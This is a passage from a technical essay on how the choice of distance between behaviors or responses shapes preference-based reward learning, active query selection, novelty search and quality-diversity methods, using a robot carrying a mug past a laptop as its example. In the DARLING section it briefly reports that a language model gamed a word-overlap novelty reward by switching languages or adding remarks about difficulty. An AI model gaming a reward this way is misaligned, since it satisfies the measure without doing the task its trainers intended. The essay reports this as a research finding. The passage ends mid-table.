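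Halpern and colleagues say the guarantee holds only relative to a fixed embedding, distance and reference space. The designer no longer has to find duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. LESS also depends on how closeness is defined. Bobu and colleagues tested it with simulated people who judged similarity partly by two features that the robot didn't know about, and LESS still inferred rewards better than the standard model did. But the simulated people chose according to LESS, so the test favored it. Bobu and colleagues add that the standard model could be better if a hidden feature made every option distinct to people.

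Avoiding a single reward doesn't fully solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which choose responses at random, with probabilities set so that people would not, on average, prefer any other mixture. In the three-response example, a and c get about 42% each and b gets 15%. Adding an exact copy of c leaves the combined share of c and its copy at 42%. But if people even slightly prefer a near-copy to c, and the two do equally well against a and b, the near-copy takes all of c's probability.

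The smoothness condition is the most doubtful assumption for text, because adding "not" can reverse what people think of a response while changing only one word. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to a paraphrase about a polar bear study, and the ninth placed the two equally close.

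That example is worse than average. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and checked whether the first sentence in each pair was closer to the second or to its own negation.

| How similar people rated the pair (0 to 1) | Negation closer than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

Embedding models thus usually place a close paraphrase nearer to the original sentence than a negation, but they get almost one case in four wrong. They place a negated sentence about as near to the original as one that is only roughly equivalent. In a harder test that combined negations with antonyms, the models picked the right paraphrase from three options 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Three embedding models built on large language models averaged 65%, with the best at 82%. Cao did not test the model used for the Paris descriptions.

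Models that embed sound and text together have similar trouble. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that they embedded a request to exclude a sound at least as close to a request for that sound as to a paraphrase of the original request. When ranking recordings, the models still favored those that contained the unwanted sound.

However, the vectors often contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how far adding "not" moved a phrase's vector in a model for images and text. The shift was 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the usual similarity score makes little use of it. Cao recovered some of this information by giving more weight to the dimensions that separate negations from paraphrases. With 200 training examples, accuracy on the harder test rose from 59% to 74%.

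In a simpler test, similar reweighting slightly reduced the match with people's general similarity ratings, which depend mostly on topic. Cao therefore recommends using the new weights only for tasks where negation matters.

Suppose the responses at (1,1) and (0.9,1) are "carry the mug over the laptop" and "do not carry the mug over the laptop". The weighted likelihood gives the comparison between them a weight of 0.025 × 0.395, or about 0.01, and gives the comparison between (0,0) and (0.9,1) a weight of 0.13, about 14 times as much. People's answers to the question that matters most for the laptop would then have very little influence on the reward model. If each response has its own reward, the model can still rank the two correctly, since other comparisons also provide evidence about them. The ranking is harder to learn for a network that scores responses from the same embedding, because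 the network must give very different rewards to nearly identical vectors.

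## Choosing which comparisons to ask people about

The weights that Procaccia and colleagues propose reduce the influence of near-duplicates after people have compared them. A learner can also avoid collecting redundant answers. Each answer reveals little, so a robot that chooses its questions badly quickly uses up people's patience.

### Why the most informative questions repeat each other

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(ξ). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's choice between two trajectories then depends only on w · ψ, where

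ψ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B)

is the question's feature difference. If two questions have the same ψ, the learner treats them as the same question, however different the trajectories look.

The learner keeps a sample of weight vectors that fit the answers so far. It scores each question by mutual information, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The score is high when the sampled vectors make confident but conflicting predictions. If half of them give one answer a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, the question scores 0.71 bits. If they all give it 50%, the question scores zero.

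Searching for the best question after every answer is slow. On four simulated tasks it took between 36 and 146 seconds per question, and on a fifth it did not finish in a reasonable time. Choosing questions in batches of ten took 3 to 4 seconds per question and lets several people answer in parallel. The timing comparison is somewhat uneven, because the slow method designed new trajectories for each question while the batch methods chose from a ready-made set.

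With a batch, though, the learner has to pick all ten questions before it sees any answers. Small changes to a trajectory barely affect the score, so the ten highest-scoring questions are often near-copies of each other. If the best question is whether the owner prefers trip A or trip C, the next best questions will probably be about slightly different routes past the same laptop. Once the owner has answered one, the others add little. Ideally the learner would maximize the joint information from all ten answers, but even 200 candidate questions allow about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten, too many to check one by one.

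### Using a distance to spread out a batch

Biyik and colleagues therefore keep the individual scores and add a distance. They generate 500,000 random questions, keep the 200 with the highest scores, and pick ten of those in one of several ways, using the Euclidean distance between ψ vectors:

- Medoid selection sorts the 200 questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. It doesn't use the cluster's average, because there may be no pair of trajectories that matches it.
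- Boundary medoid selection does the same with only the questions on the outer edge of the set, which tend to be farther apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two closest questions, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.
- A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over batches that favors varied ones.

The DPP measures the similarity of two questions with the kernel

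Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2s²),

where s is the bandwidth. It then builds a matrix L with entries qᵢ · Sᵢⱼ · qⱼ, where q is a question's score. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers its questions. For a batch of two, that determinant is

qᵢ² · qⱼ² · (1 − Sᵢⱼ²).

The scores favor informative questions, while the last factor falls to zero as the two questions become identical. Finding the most probable batch is computationally hard, so the algorithm adds one question at a time, always the one that makes the determinant largest. Biyik and colleagues set the bandwidth s to the expected distance between the two closest of ten random points in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. The bandwidth therefore depends on the batch size and the number of features, not on which questions people find similar.

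Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, introduced the method with a kernel that they say accepts any distance. The Euclidean distance always gives valid probabilities, but dynamic time warping can make some of them negative, for the same reason that it doesn't work in a Gaussian process. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, present a software library that includes all these batch methods. It also takes the distance between questions as an input, so the user has to choose one.

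### How a change of units changes the questions

Suppose a robot can ask the owner two of the following three questions. Each question compares two trips, one of which passes farther from the laptop. In R, that trip also takes longer.

| Question | Extra clearance | Extra time | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 decimeters | none | 0.72 |
| Q | 1 decimeter | none | 0.16 |
| R | 1 decimeter | 3 seconds | 0.14 |

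The scores assume that the owner is equally likely to gain or lose 1 unit of reward per decimeter of clearance, and equally likely to lose 0.2 or 0.4 units per second of delay.

With clearance in decimeters, P and Q are 2 apart, Q and R are 3 apart, and P and R are 3.6 apart. Successive elimination drops Q, the lower-scoring question of the closest pair. With clearance in centimeters, P and Q are 20 apart but Q and R are still 3 apart, so successive elimination drops R instead. A DPP with s = 2 makes the same switch. The scores stay the same if the learner rescales its candidate weights to match the new unit.

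R is the only question that makes the owner trade clearance against time. When distance is measured in centimeters, the robot asks P and Q, which are both about clearance, and asks nothing about delay. This batch is also slightly less informative, because after an answer to P, Q would add only 0.030 bits, while R would add 0.036.

The formula can also lead to repeated questions. "C or A?" is the same question as "A or C?", but swapping the options turns ψ into −ψ, which may be far from ψ. A designer can prevent this repetition by treating ψ and −ψ as the same point.

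### How the methods compared

In the 2024 paper, Biyik and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a robot tossing an object into a basket, a lunar lander and a swimming robot. For each task, they drew 100 random weight vectors and simulated people who answered without mistakes. Each simulated person answered 60 questions, or 90 for the lunar lander. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction.

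The overall ranking, from best to worst, was the DPP, successive elimination, simulated annealing (a general, time-limited search for the best joint batch), boundary medoids, medoids, and taking the highest-scoring comparisons. The DPP was significantly better than every other method on all tasks except the lunar lander, where successive elimination was best. Medoids did better than taking the highest-scoring comparisons on every task except the lunar lander, where they did no better.

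Spreading out the questions therefore helps when the distance is right. In these tests it was right by design, because the simulated people cared about exactly the features in ψ. The measure also compared only the weights of those features, so it could not detect a missing one.

In a separate study, ten people answered 150 questions each for the driving and tossing tasks, in batches chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving. Of two participants with unusual preferences, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses. The features included the distance to the other car but not whether the cars touched, so a collision and a near miss could have almost the same feature values.

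### Differences that never come up

Suppose the designer's features are a trip's duration and the mug's height above the table. Trip A, over the laptop, and trip C, around it, then have the same features, so ψ is zero. Every candidate reward gives each answer a 50% chance, so the question scores zero and isn't selected in the first round.

The distance also keeps the learner from asking pairs of questions that would reveal the problem indirectly. For example, two questions could both be about the mug's height, one with both trips over the laptop and the other with both trips around it. The owner might care about height only when there is a laptop to spill on. But both questions have the same ψ, so any batch containing both has a determinant of zero, and the learner never asks them together.

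The laptop may still vary by accident in questions about something else. The model will then treat the owner's answer as evidence about height or as a careless mistake. Random questions would sometimes pair A with C, and if people consistently chose C when the model predicted 50%, the designer would know that a feature was missing. It seems wise to reserve some questions for random pairs, or for pairs that are close under the chosen distance but far apart under another, such as distance in a video embedding. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues set aside part of each batch for exploration, but they used the same distance to spread those items out.

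Research on classification supports the same conclusion. Chilamkur and Hochbaum (2026), in *Diversity-Based Active Learning*, tested a method that repeatedly labels the item farthest from everything labeled so far. They argue that its success depends on the space in which it measures distance, and that in a poor space it may mostly select noise. Distance between raw features weights every dimension equally. Distance between the model's predicted probabilities, with extra weight on uncertain items, often worked best. But this puts any two items with the same prediction at distance zero, so if the model has not learned about the laptop, the method has no basis for choosing questions about it.

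### Asking only until the candidate rewards agree

Another drawback of mutual information is that it gives equal weight to every detail of the reward. Suppose the learner knows that the owner dislikes having a mug above the laptop, but not whether the penalty is 2 or 5. If a detour carries no penalty, the detour is better either way, so finding out which value is right would not change the robot's behavior.

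Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two candidate rewards agree. The learner picks the question Q with the highest value of

Σ_q E[ P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | Q, w) ],

where the sum runs over the possible answers q and E averages over the current candidates. Each pair of candidates counts in proportion to how well both predict the answer, so the result is the agreement that the learner can expect after hearing it. Once all the remaining candidates agree, further questions no longer help. The tests used a fixed number of questions, but a designer could use this as a stopping rule.

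This method doesn't need a distance between questions, but the designer has to define when two rewards are equivalent. Ellis and colleagues try three definitions. Under the log-likelihood definition, two rewards are equivalent if each predicts the choices that the other implies. EPIC, an existing distance between reward functions, ignores changes that can't affect the best policy, such as doubling every reward. The third, ρ-projection, converts each reward into Boltzmann choice probabilities over a set of trajectories and takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities.

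These definitions can also hide differences. Suppose two candidates give a clean delivery a reward of 5. One gives a spill on the floor 0 and a spill on the laptop −5, while the other reverses the two. Under ρ-projection, their distance is only 0.009 out of a possible 1.41, because both spills are very unlikely choices. By this measure, the learner would gain little from asking which spill is worse, even though a robot about to drop a mug would need that information.

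The first and third definitions also depend on a set of examples. Suppose two candidate rewards penalize moving over the laptop by 2 and 5. They lead to the same behavior when a detour adds no delay. On a more crowded table, where a detour adds 3 units of delay, the robot goes around the laptop under the penalty of 5 but over it under the penalty of 2. Ellis and colleagues therefore take the examples from the setting where the robot will use the reward, which differs from the setting used for the questions.

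| Setting | Questions about | Reward then applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | items with 15 random features | items in which ten of the features cluster near −1 and 1 |
| Robot feeding a patient | a Sawyer arm | a Jaco arm |
| Text | Reddit comments on veterinary questions | Reddit comments on philosophy |

In the feeding task, all three versions learned better than mutual information on all three measures of agreement. The other two settings lacked the step-by-step information that EPIC requires, but the remaining two versions beat mutual information on both measures. The paper reports improvements of up to 85%. In the text task, the log-likelihood version eventually beat ρ-projection even on ρ-projection's own measure, so matching the definition to the measure doesn't always give the best result.

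The new method has an advantage partly because it uses information about the new setting, which the mutual information method did not have. That is a fair reason to prefer it, but the results don't show that any of these definitions matches what people care about, because a program supplied all the answers and the text rewards were random combinations of features such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the post. None of these features measures whether the veterinary advice is correct.

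### Avoiding pairs that people cannot tell apart

The methods so far assume that people can answer every question. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets people skip pairs of segments that seem too similar to rank, and uses the skips to train an embedding. One part of the training loss pushes apart the two segments in each ranked pair and pulls together the two in each skipped pair. Another part takes two ranked pairs at a time and places the preferred segments closer to each other than to the rejected ones.

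CLARIFY then estimates how often people gave a clear answer at each embedding distance and favors new pairs at distances where clear answers were common. Among these, it picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

In the main tests, a program answered the questions and skipped any pair whose total rewards were close. On four tasks, it could answer 47% to 76% of CLARIFY's questions but only 13% to 32% of OPRL's, which are chosen only by how much reward models disagree. CLARIFY also produced better policies on most of the nine tasks tested. When people supplied 100 answers per run for a walking robot, the return averaged 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. People's answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL. There were only three runs of each method in this test.

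However, clear questions are not always useful. On a hammering task, the program could answer 13% of OPRL's questions and 50% of those used for a standard reward model, yet OPRL succeeded in 14.8% of trials and the standard model in 0.1%. The paper's tables give inconsistent scores for the standard model on other tasks, so this result is only suggestive. When Mu and colleagues chose only the distances with the clearest answers, success at turning a dial fell from 77.5% to 61.3%, which they attribute to a loss of diversity.

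Avoiding unclear pairs does little harm if people skip them because the difference hardly matters. Simulated labelers skip only for this reason, and in a check with human labelers, clear answers became more common as the difference in reward grew. But people may also skip a pair because a short clip doesn't show whether the cup is full, or because they are torn between protecting the laptop and saving time. CLARIFY treats all skips alike, pulling the two segments together and becoming less likely to ask about similar pairs, even though a longer clip or another camera angle might have settled the question. Recording the reason for each skip would help separate these cases.

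Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite, which is to ask about near-ties. They want to predict the preferred option in every pair, so they focus on pairs whose order is still uncertain. An estimated reward gap of 3, give or take 2, settles the order, but a gap of 0.3, give or take 0.5, does not, even though the estimate is more precise.

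The disagreement is partly about goals. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair equally, but a mistake about a near-tie usually matters little to a robot's owner. Near-ties also take many answers to settle. With a reward gap of 0.1, people choose the better option 52.5% of the time, so it would take roughly 1,500 answers about that pair alone to be reasonably sure which option is better. Answers about related pairs can reduce this number, but only if the learner correctly identifies which pairs are related.

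### Choosing questions for language models

For language models, the vectors usually come from the model itself. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose the batch with the largest value of

det( Σ ψψᵀ · p(1 − p) ),

where ψ is now the difference between two responses' vectors in the reward model's last layer, and p is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie but only 0.02 when the model is 98% sure. The best batches therefore contain responses that differ in many ways but are fairly close in reward. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and found that classical rules of this kind performed best and most consistently.

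This rule also avoids both flaws in the mug example. Rescaling a feature multiplies every batch's determinant by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, and swapping the two options has no effect. P and Q differ only in clearance, so their joint determinant is zero in any units, and the rule keeps R. It still can't select comparisons to test a difference that is missing from the vectors.

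In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) spread out the prompts instead of the feature differences. Their method starts with an uncertainty score and adds a bonus for prompts in sparsely sampled parts of the model's embedding space. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection for summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer for news summaries. Selecting by uncertainty alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, partly because about 30% of the prompts in its batches were duplicates. Melo and colleagues warn that the bonus could favor nonsensical prompts if the embedding scatters them widely.

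Later methods combine these ideas. *ActiveDPO* (2025) favors responses that differ from those people have already judged, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates uncertainty with several small reward models that share one fixed embedding. Researchers also commonly select prompts by distance. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced a reward model for generated images, used distances between sentence embeddings to choose 10,000 prompts for human judgment from 1.8 million. Such embeddings often place a sentence near its negation, so "a street with people" and "a street without people" may count as near-duplicates, and annotators are then less likely to see both.

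It is unclear how much careful selection still helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that it had little or no benefit over random selection when training models of up to 7 billion parameters directly from preferences between their own newly generated responses. The paper suggests that the models' pretraining and the variety of their responses leave little room for improvement. However, it tested only one strategy, which chose prompts by uncertainty, then filtered pairs by reward gap, and did not use embedding distance to spread them out.

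## Rewarding novelty and diversity

People can judge only behavior that the agent has already produced, and an untrained agent produces little worth judging. Designers therefore sometimes reward agents for doing something new. Defining "new" requires a distance between behaviors, so the choice of distance affects which behaviors people see even before they answer the first question.

### Novelty search

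Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ignore the goal altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, evolves a population of controllers, and those that behave least like earlier ones get to reproduce. The novelty score of a behavior x is its mean distance to the k nearest behaviors already seen:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)].

The neighbors μ come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviors whose scores exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. Repeating an archived behavior therefore gets a low score. If k = 3 and the nearest neighbors are at distances 1, 2 and 6, the score is their mean, 3.

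Rewarding novelty is meant to keep evolution from getting stuck in dead ends. If a robot in a maze earns reward for stopping near the goal, evolution may settle on robots that drive into a blind alley beside it. Lehman and Stanley tested this in a maze with several such traps. In 40 runs of each method, rewarding closeness to the goal solved the maze 3 times, selecting parents at random 4 times, and novelty search 39 times.

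The outer walls contributed to this success by limiting how many new places a robot could reach. Without two of them, robots could always find an unvisited spot outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100.

### Where a run ends and how it gets there

Lehman and Stanley described each run by the robot's final position. Researchers still describe maze runs this way, for instance in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026). If runs are described by their whole path instead, the search rewards different discoveries.

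Suppose a maze has left and right corridors that both lead from (0,0) to a goal at (4,0). The archive contains one run, which took the left corridor through (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1) and then waited at the goal until time 6. The table gives the novelty of three other runs, measured by both the distance between end points and the step-by-step distance between paths.

| New run | End point | Whole path |
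|---|---|---|
| Left corridor, but stops at (3,1) | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Right corridor to the goal | 0 | 6 |
| Left corridor to the goal, after going back to the start once | 0 | 7.89 |

A search for new end points favors the run that stops short and doesn't reward discovering the right corridor, while a search for new paths rewards that discovery but rewards dithering in the left corridor even more. In the mug example, all four trips end at (4,0), so a search for new end points would not reward keeping both a trip over the laptop and a trip around it.

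As Lehman and Stanley expected, describing a robot's run by 200 positions instead of one did not significantly slow novelty search in solving the maze. Merging nearby end points also did little harm unless the grid was very coarse. With only 16 cells, the search took about three times as long. Describing each run only by the robot's final distance from the goal worked much worse, and the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 attempts. This description treats places at the same distance from the goal as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of the maze, so a robot that reaches an important new junction may count as a repeat.

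These tests measured how soon any robot reached the goal, not how many different routes the search found. To compare descriptions on variety too, researchers need a way to count kinds of behavior.

### Keeping the best behavior of each kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduces an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, makes a modified copy, and measures the copy's features and performance. It stores the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a solution that performs worse. In the robot example, the result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination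 of height and weight.

The grid works like a distance that treats all behaviors in a cell as identical. Suppose the features are again only duration and the mug's height, so trips A and C fall into the same cell, and shorter routes perform better. A is 4 units long and C is 4.83, so MAP-Elites keeps A, which goes over the laptop, and discards C, which goes around it. If a designer then draws questions from the map, people can't express a preference for C.

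Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, tested how the choice of description affects such searches. They ran 15 methods 20 times on each of three mazes. One description was the robot's end point. The other was a coarse record of its route, showing which of four compass directions the robot mostly faced in each fifth of the run, which allows 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns. They scored every method by how many of these patterns it found and how close to the goal the best robot for each pattern got.

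In the two harder mazes, methods that searched only for new direction patterns made less progress toward the goal than a method that rewarded closeness to it. A robot can produce every pattern without leaving a trap. Methods that used end points, alone or with directions, made more progress than the goal-based one.

The effect on variety depended on the maze. In the easiest one, methods that searched by direction pattern with added pressure for performance collected more good patterns than searches by end point. In the hardest maze, searching by end point gave the better collection of direction patterns, even though the search did not target them. A method that used both descriptions was among the best in all three mazes. This suggests that a designer who wants variety in one respect may also need a second distance that helps the agent reach good behavior at all.

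The designer still chooses both distances. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues more generally that exploration and diversity in novelty search depend on the practitioner's beliefs, because the practitioner decides how to describe behavior.

### Exploring before anyone answers a question

PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm that several methods above extend, begins with a search of this kind. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) observe that an untrained agent acts at random, so it visits few kinds of state and its behavior is hard to judge. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, adds that people's answers about clips of this behavior can't convey much.

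PEBBLE therefore trains the agent to explore before it asks anything. In this stage, the reward for reaching state s is

r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest of the states the agent has already visited. This reward approximates the entropy of the visited states, which is high when the agent spreads its time over many different ones. Unlike novelty search, PEBBLE compares single states and not whole runs, and uses only the k-th distance instead of an average.

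The straight-line distance between states again depends on units. Suppose a robot arm's state consists of a mug's position in centimeters and its tilt in radians. Moving the mug so that the k-th nearest state is 10 centimeters away earns a reward of log 10, or 2.3. Tipping it a quarter turn away from familiar states earns log 1.57, or 0.45. If the designer records tilt in degrees, the same quarter turn earns log 90, or 4.5. The first clips will probably show mugs in many places but at few angles if tilt is in radians, and at many angles if it is in degrees.

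People then judge pairs of those clips. PEBBLE can pick pairs for which several reward models' predictions differ, or pairs that the model predicts are nearly tied, but only from clips the agent has recorded. Lee and colleagues report that the exploration stage makes each answer considerably more useful. However, the exploration reward doesn't distinguish harmless discoveries from harmful ones, so it would also reward pouring coffee over a new part of the table.

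### Learning from people what counts as different

In October 2023, two groups independently proposed using human judgments to learn a distance between behaviors, then using that distance to search for diverse behavior. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one of these methods, QDHF. A person sees three behaviors and judges whether the second or the third is more like the first. A linear formula turns each behavior's features into a short vector, which had two entries in the experiments. Training fits the formula to the judgments with a triplet loss, as in SIRL, and MAP-Elites uses the vector's entries as the axes of its grid.

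The first behaviors in a search are random and mostly poor, so judgments about them may not help tell good behaviors apart. QDHF therefore collects judgments in four rounds, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, and updates the formula each time.

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a simulated ten-joint arm, using 1,000 judgments, and on a robot in a maze, using 200. A program made the judgments by comparing the end positions of the arm or robot. The scores below add up the best performance in each cell of a grid of true end positions, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Found" counts everything the search came across, and "kept" counts only what was in its map at the end.

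| Source of the distance | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True end positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgments of random behaviors only | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| No judgments (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF found nearly as much as a search that used the true positions. But it kept much less, because its learned distance put behaviors with different end positions into the same cell, and QDHF kept only the best behavior in each cell. In the maze, its final collection scored no better than one built without any judgments.

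When the researchers varied the number of judgments on the arm task, the final score correlated strongly with how accurately the learned distance predicted judgments it had not been trained on. They suggest that a designer can use this accuracy to tell whether the search has enough feedback. This is plausible, but more judgments improve both the accuracy and the score, so the correlation alone can't show that a more accurate distance always gives more diversity.

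For images, Ding and colleagues replaced the human judges with DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of 20,000 image triplets. QDHF used 10,000 of DreamSim's judgments to search for varied pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The average distance between the pictures it found was 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the best-matching random samples, and they matched the prompt about as well. DreamSim also measured these distances, so the test favored QDHF.

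A blind study with human raters is better evidence. They found QDHF's pictures more diverse in 67% of comparisons and the random samples in 25%. They preferred QDHF's set in 58% and the random samples in 32%. Raters didn't always prefer the set they found more diverse. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most found QDHF's set more diverse, but more than half preferred the random samples. For another prompt, QDHF produced day and night scenes of a city with little other variety, which the researchers attribute to DreamSim distinguishing poorly between cityscapes. A model used in place of human judgment can thus limit which differences the search looks for.

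Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, ask for more in each judgment. Their method, DivHF, presents three trajectories and asks which two are most alike and which two are most different. The answer puts all three pairs in order, so it has six possible values, compared with two for QDHF. If trajectories 1 and 2 are most alike and 1 and 3 most different, training maximizes

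exp(λ · s₁₂) / [exp(λ · s₁₂) + exp(λ · s₁₃)],

where s is the cosine similarity between two trajectories' vectors and λ sets how sharply the model distinguishes them. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with similarity in place of reward.

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots. They wanted a collection of gaits that use the feet in different proportions, so that a damaged robot could switch to one that still works. A program answered 25,000 questions per robot by comparing the share of time that each foot touched the ground. People would need almost 190 hours to answer that many questions at 27 seconds each, the time per choice in the study by Dennler and colleagues. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of questions is a limitation.

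The table shows how often each learned distance ordered all three pairs correctly, which guessing would do 17% of the time. It also gives the final score for quality and diversity as a percentage of the score with the true description.

| Robot | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, QDHF's loss | Accuracy, DivHF | Score, autoencoder | Score, QDHF's loss | Score, DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
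| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 40% | 29% | 48% |

DivHF did better than QDHF's loss on three of the four robots, but the distance stayed fixed during the search, so the comparison did not test the complete QDHF method. Even DivHF reached at most about half the score possible with the true description.

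The results also weaken the link between accuracy and diversity. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF predicted only 35% of the orderings but reached 54% of the best possible score, while the full version reached 33%. Two other less accurate versions also beat the full one. One possible reason is that the accuracy test used trajectories collected beforehand, whereas the search produces new ones. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with reward models.

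### New answers from language models

Training a language model on human preferences or correct answers tends to make its answers more alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, counteract this with a method called DARLING. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. A classifier, trained on human annotations for chat, decides which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is

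quality × diversity,

where quality comes from a reward model or, in math, from checking the result.

Suppose the model writes four jokes, and two of them use the same pun. Those two each have a diversity of 2/3, and the others each have a diversity of 1. If the reward model gives the two punning jokes a score of 6 and another joke a score of 5, multiplying by diversity gives rewards of 4 and 5, so training favors the joke with the lower score. Unlike novelty search, DARLING keeps no archive of past answers, so a joke that the model has written throughout training still counts as new if it appears only once among the current answers.

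Li and colleagues compared the classifier with a simpler measure based on word overlap, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the math results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference model's. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

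| Reward | Distinct answers in chat | Win rate in chat | Math, one attempt | Math, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.3 | 31.9% | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 2.3 | 52.6% | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × word overlap | 3.6 | 53.8% | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 5.5 | 55.2% | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The count of distinct answers is biased toward DARLING, because the benchmark decides which answers are distinct using a classifier trained on the same annotations as DARLING's own. The math results avoid this problem because they depend only on whether answers are correct. They support the view that trying different approaches helps a model find solutions it would otherwise miss.

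Rewarding unusual word sequences slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy in math. Li and colleagues found that the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Such text counts as new when novelty is measured by word overlap, but it doesn't help solve the problem.

An embedding would prevent some of these tricks but has its own weaknesses. Suppose one answer is "carry the mug over the laptop" and the model writes another.

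| Second answer | New by word overlap | Likely embedding distance | Correct decision for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take the cup across the computer" | 100% | small | same |
| "do not carry the mug over the laptop" | 40% | small | different |

A diversity reward based on word overlap gives the paraphrase full credit and the opposite instruction less than half. One based on embeddings would probably give little credit to either, since Cao found that embedding models often place a sentence near its negation. Li and colleagues did not test an embedding-based reward. A good classifier gets both cases right, but it depends on what its annotators count as the same. In math, a larger Llama model, rather than people, decided which solutions were equivalent.

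Whether two answers count as the same can also depend on what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which store to try first for a leather wallet, and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model names Amazon four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, but a user who wanted only a store's name would probably call them the same.

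## When a distance carries the designer's values

The user who wanted the name of a wallet store and the researchers who counted two Bellroy answers as distinct used different standards of sameness, and neither standard is wrong. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that every judgment of similarity depends on such a standard. If he is right, a designer can't choose a distance between behaviors on technical grounds alone.

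### Similar in what respect?

Goodman's 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* describes the bags at an airport check-in. A spectator notices shape and color, a pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about owner and destination, so they may disagree about which bags are most alike. Another example has two glasses of colorless liquid and a third of bright red liquid. The colorless pair look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye, so a thirsty person should group the red liquid with the water.

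Goodman applies the same point to behavior. Someone who swats a fly and then hears "Do that again" may ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same movements. A distance between outcomes fits the first reading, and a distance that compares arm positions step by step fits the second. Goodman says the right grouping of ordinary actions varies with our purposes and interests.

Counting shared properties doesn't remove the need for a purpose. If every possible group of things defines a property, any two things share the same number of properties. The physicist Satosi Watanabe published a version of this result in 1969. It became known as the ugly duckling theorem because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The four mug trips show how it works.

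| Trip | Late | Goes around the laptop | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
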